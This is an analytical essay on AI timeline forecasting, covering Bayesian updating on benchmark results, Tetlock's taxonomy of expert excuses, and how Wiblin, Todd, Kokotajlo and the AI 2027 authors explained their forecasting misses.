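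People who expect the same score on the next benchmark can still disagree about what it means. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, whose AGI timelines differ by well over a decade, largely because Erdil considers benchmarks a weaker guide to AGI than Lifland does.

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should move someone who is undecided between two views:

New odds = old odds × chance of the result on the short view ÷ chance of the result on the long view

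Suppose a reader gives even odds to AGI by 2030 and AGI after 2040. A model then reaches a benchmark score that was 60% likely if AGI arrives by 2030 and 50% likely if it arrives after 2040. The odds become 1.2 to 1, so the reader's probability for AGI by 2030 rises from 50% to about 55%. Ten independent results like this would raise it to 86%. But benchmark results are far from independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on several of the survey's tests rise together, perhaps because they measure the same underlying ability, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than two or three independent results.

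A result that was much more likely on one view than on the other would be stronger evidence. For example, a reader might have thought there was a 30% chance on the short view, but only 3% on the long one, that an AI could by now learn an ordinary office job in six months as well as a new employee does. If an AI did this, a reader who started at even odds would move to 10 to 1 in favor of the short view. The speakers disagree most about this kind of ability, and they also have the fewest settled claims about it.

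Projecting the measured pace forward is no safer. The AI Futures Project calculated that at 65% of the scenario's speed, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030. At the 75% pace given in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, AI would be able to replace a leading company's software engineers by mid-2027, and at 60% it would take until early 2028. All of these dates assume that the scenario has the remaining steps right. The grading so far covers its opening chapters, which don't test whether automated coding leads to superintelligence within a year or two.

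The experts' own AGI dates are also hard to interpret. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open whether experts recently shortened their timelines because of evidence or are continuing an old habit of placing AGI about 15 to 25 years away. A forecaster with that habit could predict every benchmark result correctly for a decade and still be wrong about AGI.

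## How speakers explained their misses

Some speakers have publicly explained why their forecasts were wrong, or why they think they weren't. Their reasons affect how far to trust their next forecast, because someone who misread a trend needs a different method, while someone whose date was too early may only need a later one.

### Tetlock's list of defences

The psychologist Philip Tetlock started scoring political experts' forecasts after he watched advisers on the left and right explain away their mistakes about the Soviet Union. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that the experts split ten points among three outcomes for each question, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. In total, 284 experts made 28,000 forecasts, according to a summary of Tetlock's talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007).

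Tetlock published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. In a review with the same title, LeCompte lists, from *Expert Political Judgment*, seven defences that experts used after a failed forecast:

1. The test of the forecast was flawed.
2. An unlikely outside event got in the way.
3. It nearly happened.
4. It will happen, but later.
5. Nobody can predict such things.
6. It was the right mistake to make, given the stakes.
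7. It was bad luck.

Any of these defences can be true. An event correctly given a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten, and bad luck is then the correct explanation. But the experts used the defences selectively, and refused to accept "I was almost right" from their rivals.

Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them. He compared how far they changed their minds with how far Bayes' rule said they should. After a failed forecast, hedgehogs moved 19% of the way and foxes 59%. If a failure should cut an expert's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical hedgehog would still be at about 74% and a typical fox at about 62%. After a success, foxes moved about the same share of the way, 60%, but hedgehogs moved 80%, about four times their share after a failure.

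### Six explanations for a failed AI forecast

AI forecasters' explanations fall into six kinds, and each makes a claim that someone can check.

| Explanation | What has to be true | Example | Closest defence on Tetlock's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right but early | The event happens by a new date that the speaker names | The *AI 2027* authors, who moved their story's later events back by a year or more | It will happen, but later |
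| True within a narrower scope | The claim holds for a group the speaker had already singled out | Amodei on code at "some places" | It nearly happened |
| Misunderstood by listeners | The original words rule out what listeners took them to mean | The *AI 2027* authors on the year in their title | The test was flawed |
| The capability arrived but adoption lagged | AI can do the task when someone tries it, and the forecast was about ability | Kokotajlo on AI propaganda | None |
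| The measure was wrong | A better measurement gives a different answer | The *AI 2027* authors on how much AI speeds up research | The test was flawed |
| Plain admission of error | The speaker identifies the mistaken belief | Todd on trends | None |

Saying that a missed prediction was "right but early" is worthless without a new date, because no outcome can disprove it. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), which Tetlock co-wrote, describes the undated version, in which the event "will happen eventually".

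The adoption defence is the hardest to check, because low use can also mean that the AI isn't good enough. In 2026 Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, disagreed about this with the blogger behind Second Thoughts, who had pointed to companies' difficulties in fitting AI into their work. Lifland thought such anecdotes should count for little against the extraordinary growth in revenue. The blogger replied that revenue, though extremely high for such a young technology, was extremely low for one as capable as the benchmarks implied. He thought the gap could come from slow adoption, from weaknesses that benchmarks miss, or from both. Revenue alone can't separate these causes. Direct trials such as the AI-run café in Stockholm are better evidence, because the AI performed badly there even though it was already in use.

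Warning of danger too early does less harm than warning too late, so people who forecast danger may be tempted to defend a wrong date as "the right mistake". The difference in harm may be a good reason to give the warning, but it doesn't make the date more accurate.

### Clarification or retreat

Narrowing a claim after it fails is a clarification if the speaker stated or clearly implied the narrower reading when making the claim, and a retreat if not. Amodei's defence of his 90% forecast is part clarification and part retreat, because he had said that programmers would still have work to do but hadn't limited the forecast to certain companies.

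The AI Futures Project's explanation for *AI 2027* is mostly justified. In January 2026 it published a post on how its forecasts had changed, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings". People who thought the whole group had predicted superintelligence in 2027 had misunderstood, since Alexander called the story a fast scenario when it came out. Wiblin adds that the group expected a superhuman AI coder about a year and a half later than in the story. But part of the later date is a revision rather than a clarification, because the AI Futures Project wrote in February that its timelines "got longer" over 2025.

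The test needs the original transcript, because Tetlock's experts remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been. It also doesn't work when the wording is vague. *Forecasting Tournaments* notes that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, so a speaker who said only "might" can later claim to have meant either without contradicting the transcript.

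### Wiblin's two retrospectives

On 29 January 2026, Wiblin recorded an episode on why expectations of AGI had moved later during 2025. He cited the reasoning models' narrow skills, the cost of letting them think for longer, and an estimate by the researcher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as pre-training. Some agents also seemed to cost as much per hour as a human engineer. Wiblin concluded that progress in 2026 and 2027 wouldn't necessarily match 2025's.

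He said at the time that he wasn't "that confident" in this argument, because AI companies had always found something new to scale up when the previous method stopped producing gains. He also mentioned that many people thought Claude Opus 4.5 was already solving the problem of unreliable agents.

In July, Wiblin said the episode "might just be the worst-timed thing I've ever published". He then went through the year's evidence and said how each item had affected his own timeline:

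| Evidence | Effect on his date for AGI |
|---|---|
| Very useful agents arrived about a year before he might have guessed | Sooner |
| AI revenue grew even faster than he expected | Sooner |
| Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its research | Sooner |
| Claude Mythos put AI about three months ahead of the trend | Sooner |
| Longer thinking turned out to cost less than he had believed | Sooner |
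| AI produced an original result in mathematics | Unclear |
| METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months | None, because he expected it |
| AI remained bad at messy work | Later |

Overall, his timeline shortened by about a year. In January he said that fully automated AI research would shock him in 2027, was imaginable in 2028 and began to seem plausible in 2029 or 2030. In July he moved each of these a year earlier, making 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible.

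He gave a figure only for the total change, so nobody can check how much each reason contributed. The five reasons for an earlier date also overlap. Useful agents probably caused much of the revenue growth and some of the faster research at Anthropic. The fifth reason mostly cancels an argument he had made in January, because Redwood Research found that AI's cost relative to a human's hadn't risen as tasks got longer. A one-year change is therefore more reasonable than it would be after five separate surprises.

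Wiblin also remembered his January claim as slightly weaker than it was. He had said longer thinking accounted for "more than two-thirds" of the reasoning models' improvement, but in July he recalled suggesting that it might explain "more than half" of the gains seen through 2025. The softer wording did little to protect him, since he still withdrew much of the argument.

He said that the agents had surprised him, rather than defending himself by pointing to his January doubts, which had turned out to be justified. By July, his best explanation for the agents' sudden improvement was that scaling and reinforcement learning had worked again.

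In the July episode, Wiblin recalled tweeting a year or two earlier that AI mathematics might be on the verge of a renaissance, and said this hadn't happened, "at least not yet". Three months later, OpenAI published full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, so his tweet had been right but early.

### Todd's two mistakes

In March 2025 Todd published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing hype from company heads. When he reviewed the article in October 2026, he concluded that his forecasts for the end of 2026 had instead been too cautious, with about three on track and three or four too slow.

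He gave two main reasons. The first was that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. METR's time horizon, for example, would grow about 11-fold over two years if it doubled every seven months, and 64-fold if it doubled every four months. A forecast halfway between them, counting in doublings, would be 26-fold growth. That forecast would be too low by a factor of about 2.4 if the faster trend continued, and too high by the same factor if the old trend returned.

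Splitting the difference can be reasonable for a forecaster who considers both trends equally likely and has to give a single number, because choosing the middle limits the worst error. But the middle number is unlikely to be right, because it matches neither trend. Giving both numbers and a probability for each trend would have been more useful. Todd's clearer mistake, which he also admits, was to put too little weight on progress speeding up further.

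The second reason was that he had judged benchmark progress by percentage points and hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%. For example, in August 2025 he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would rise from 24% at the start of 2025 to 32% at the end of 2026. That would increase the odds of a correct answer by only about 50% in two years, when they had grown more than tenfold in the last two months of 2024.

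Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Any improvement may be partly due to timing, because a forecast for the end of 2026 is easier to make in December 2025 than in March 2025. A fairer check would compare his improvement with that of other members of his forecasting panel who answered the same questions at the same time.

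### The AI Futures authors on faster research

*AI 2027* depends heavily on "uplift", which is how much faster a company's AI research goes when its staff use AI. When the authors graded the scenario in February 2026, they found that uplift had advanced at only 17% of the scenario's pace. Second Thoughts called uplift the most important part of the forecast and took the figure to mean that uplift was 17% of what the authors had predicted.

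Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% figure measured pace and that the starting point explained most of it. They had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers in April 2025. Replying to another reader, an AI Futures Project author said that METR's trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down, hadn't come out when they wrote the scenario. They now thought AI was helping about as much in late 2025 as they had originally estimated for early 2025. Kokotajlo said the line had roughly the slope they expected but was lower throughout.

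An invented example shows how this produces such a low score. Suppose the scenario has AI making research 20% faster at the start, with the gain rising by two percentage points a month. In reality the gain starts at 5% and rises just as quickly. After nine months it is 23%, a level the scenario reached after a month and a half. The pace is

1.5 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.17

although the two lines rise at the same speed. After 24 months, the same lines would give a pace of 0.69. A better score on uplift in a later grading therefore wouldn't necessarily show that progress had sped up.

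The explanation is sound, and the blogger corrected his post. But the mistake still affects the forecast, because in the example AI reaches every subsequent level seven and a half months later than in the scenario. One author suggested that the grade was "arguably" too harsh. It is too harsh as a measure of how fast uplift was growing, but forecasting when AI will automate research also requires the right starting level.

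According to Wiblin, the first model also did not allow for AI research getting harder as researchers use up the easier improvements. Including this moved the predicted dates back by one to two years. Unlike the low starting point, this omission was an error about how AI progress works.

In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* still gave uplift, which the forecasters had misjudged in 2025, the most weight of the three measures in its model. Lifland had called the uplift figure "more of an educated guess". The update acknowledged that time horizon is easier to measure, but argued that it was clearer what level of uplift would correspond to fully automated coding than what level of revenue or time horizon would.

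### Kokotajlo on his 2021 essay

Kokotajlo reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, in an interview with Collier (2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). He foresaw models that write "notes to self" before answering and groups of AI agents that check one another's work. He said he had reasoned from what the technology could obviously do next, but "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. By contrast, LeCompte says the experts Tetlock studied tended to credit their successes to shrewdness.

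He admitted several errors directly:

- He overestimated how quickly companies would build new chip factories. He had expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse.
- He was "totally wrong" about how companies would train agents. He had imagined language models learning from games such as *Diplomacy*, but the companies used problems in mathematics, coding and web research.
- He expected AI assistants to play video games with their users. He hadn't worked out how expensive it would be to process the images, or how little revenue it would bring in.
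- He probably gave too much weight to market forces in shaping how chatbots talk about their own feelings.

Kokotajlo was less direct about propaganda. The essay predicted a flood of persuasive AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, each with its own technology. He said he had "basically missed this". His usual explanation was that governments, companies and political campaigns had been slower to use the technology than he feared, but he was no longer sure this was true. He then said the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, since bot farm operators don't publish their results. This is possible, but it would make the forecast almost impossible to disprove. The split into separate internets would have been visible, and it didn't happen. He eventually said he was "probably just wrong about this overall".

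Kokotajlo rejected Collier's suggestion that people with short timelines underestimate how long things take in the physical world. He replied that chip factories were only one example and that he had specifically predicted no GDP growth from AI by 2026. He had also expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots, and by his count it was already billions. The GDP prediction was in the original essay, so he was clarifying his position rather than retreating from it.

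Tetlock's research gives a reason to distrust Kokotajlo's method of writing detailed scenarios, because imagining a scenario in detail makes it seem more likely. LeCompte reports limited evidence that this makes forecasts less accurate, especially for foxes (forecasters who draw on many ideas rather than one big theory). Kokotajlo agrees that a full story is much less likely to come true than a single prediction, but argues that writing the story can reveal gaps in a view that seemed plausible in outline. His 2021 essay did well enough to show that the method can work, but one success is too little evidence that it usually works.

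### Who corrected themselves, and whether it helped

People on both sides have corrected themselves in public. Karpathy reversed his view of coding agents within two months, and Chollet accepted o3's ARC-AGI score at once. Christiano, whose timeline was moderate, wrote in March 2026 that the world was "around the 90th percentile" of his timelines from 2019 and 2021, apparently meaning that AI had moved faster than in about nine-tenths of the futures he had considered likely. He added that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. Wiblin also cites an article by the policy researcher Helen Toner, who wrote that the long-standing sceptics Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun once thought human-level AI was decades away and now expect it in about ten years.

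These examples can't show which camp corrects itself more often, because they don't include everything the guests said later. Short-timeline speakers have also had more forecasts come due, while Erdil and Besiroglu, who gave dates around 2040 or 2045, have no missed AGI deadline to explain. Among the short-timeline speakers, Kokotajlo and Lifland criticized their own forecasts most thoroughly, in a detailed published scorecard. Amodei and Musk had the clearest misses, but Amodei defended his forecast about code and Musk replaced a failed date with a later one.

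The evidence that corrections improve later forecasts is mixed. *AI 2027* avoided two of the errors in Kokotajlo's first essay. By his account, it didn't predict a wave of AI propaganda by mid-2026, and its agents learned from coding and web browsing instead of games. But he and his co-authors wrote it in 2025, when companies were already training agents that way, so he needed no special insight to get the training right. They also moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025, but that change is harder to judge because AGI hasn't arrived and their estimate of the pace rose again in August 2026.

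Corrections can also be badly timed. Wiblin explained the pessimism of 2025 just as it was ending, then expressed disappointment with AI mathematics shortly before its biggest successes. Both times he was responding sensibly to the latest evidence, but a few months of news was a poor predictor of the next few months.

Todd's second correction is the easiest to test because anyone can apply it to other benchmarks. On FrontierMath, extending the odds would have given a date about four months too late, while Todd's original forecast was more than three years too late.
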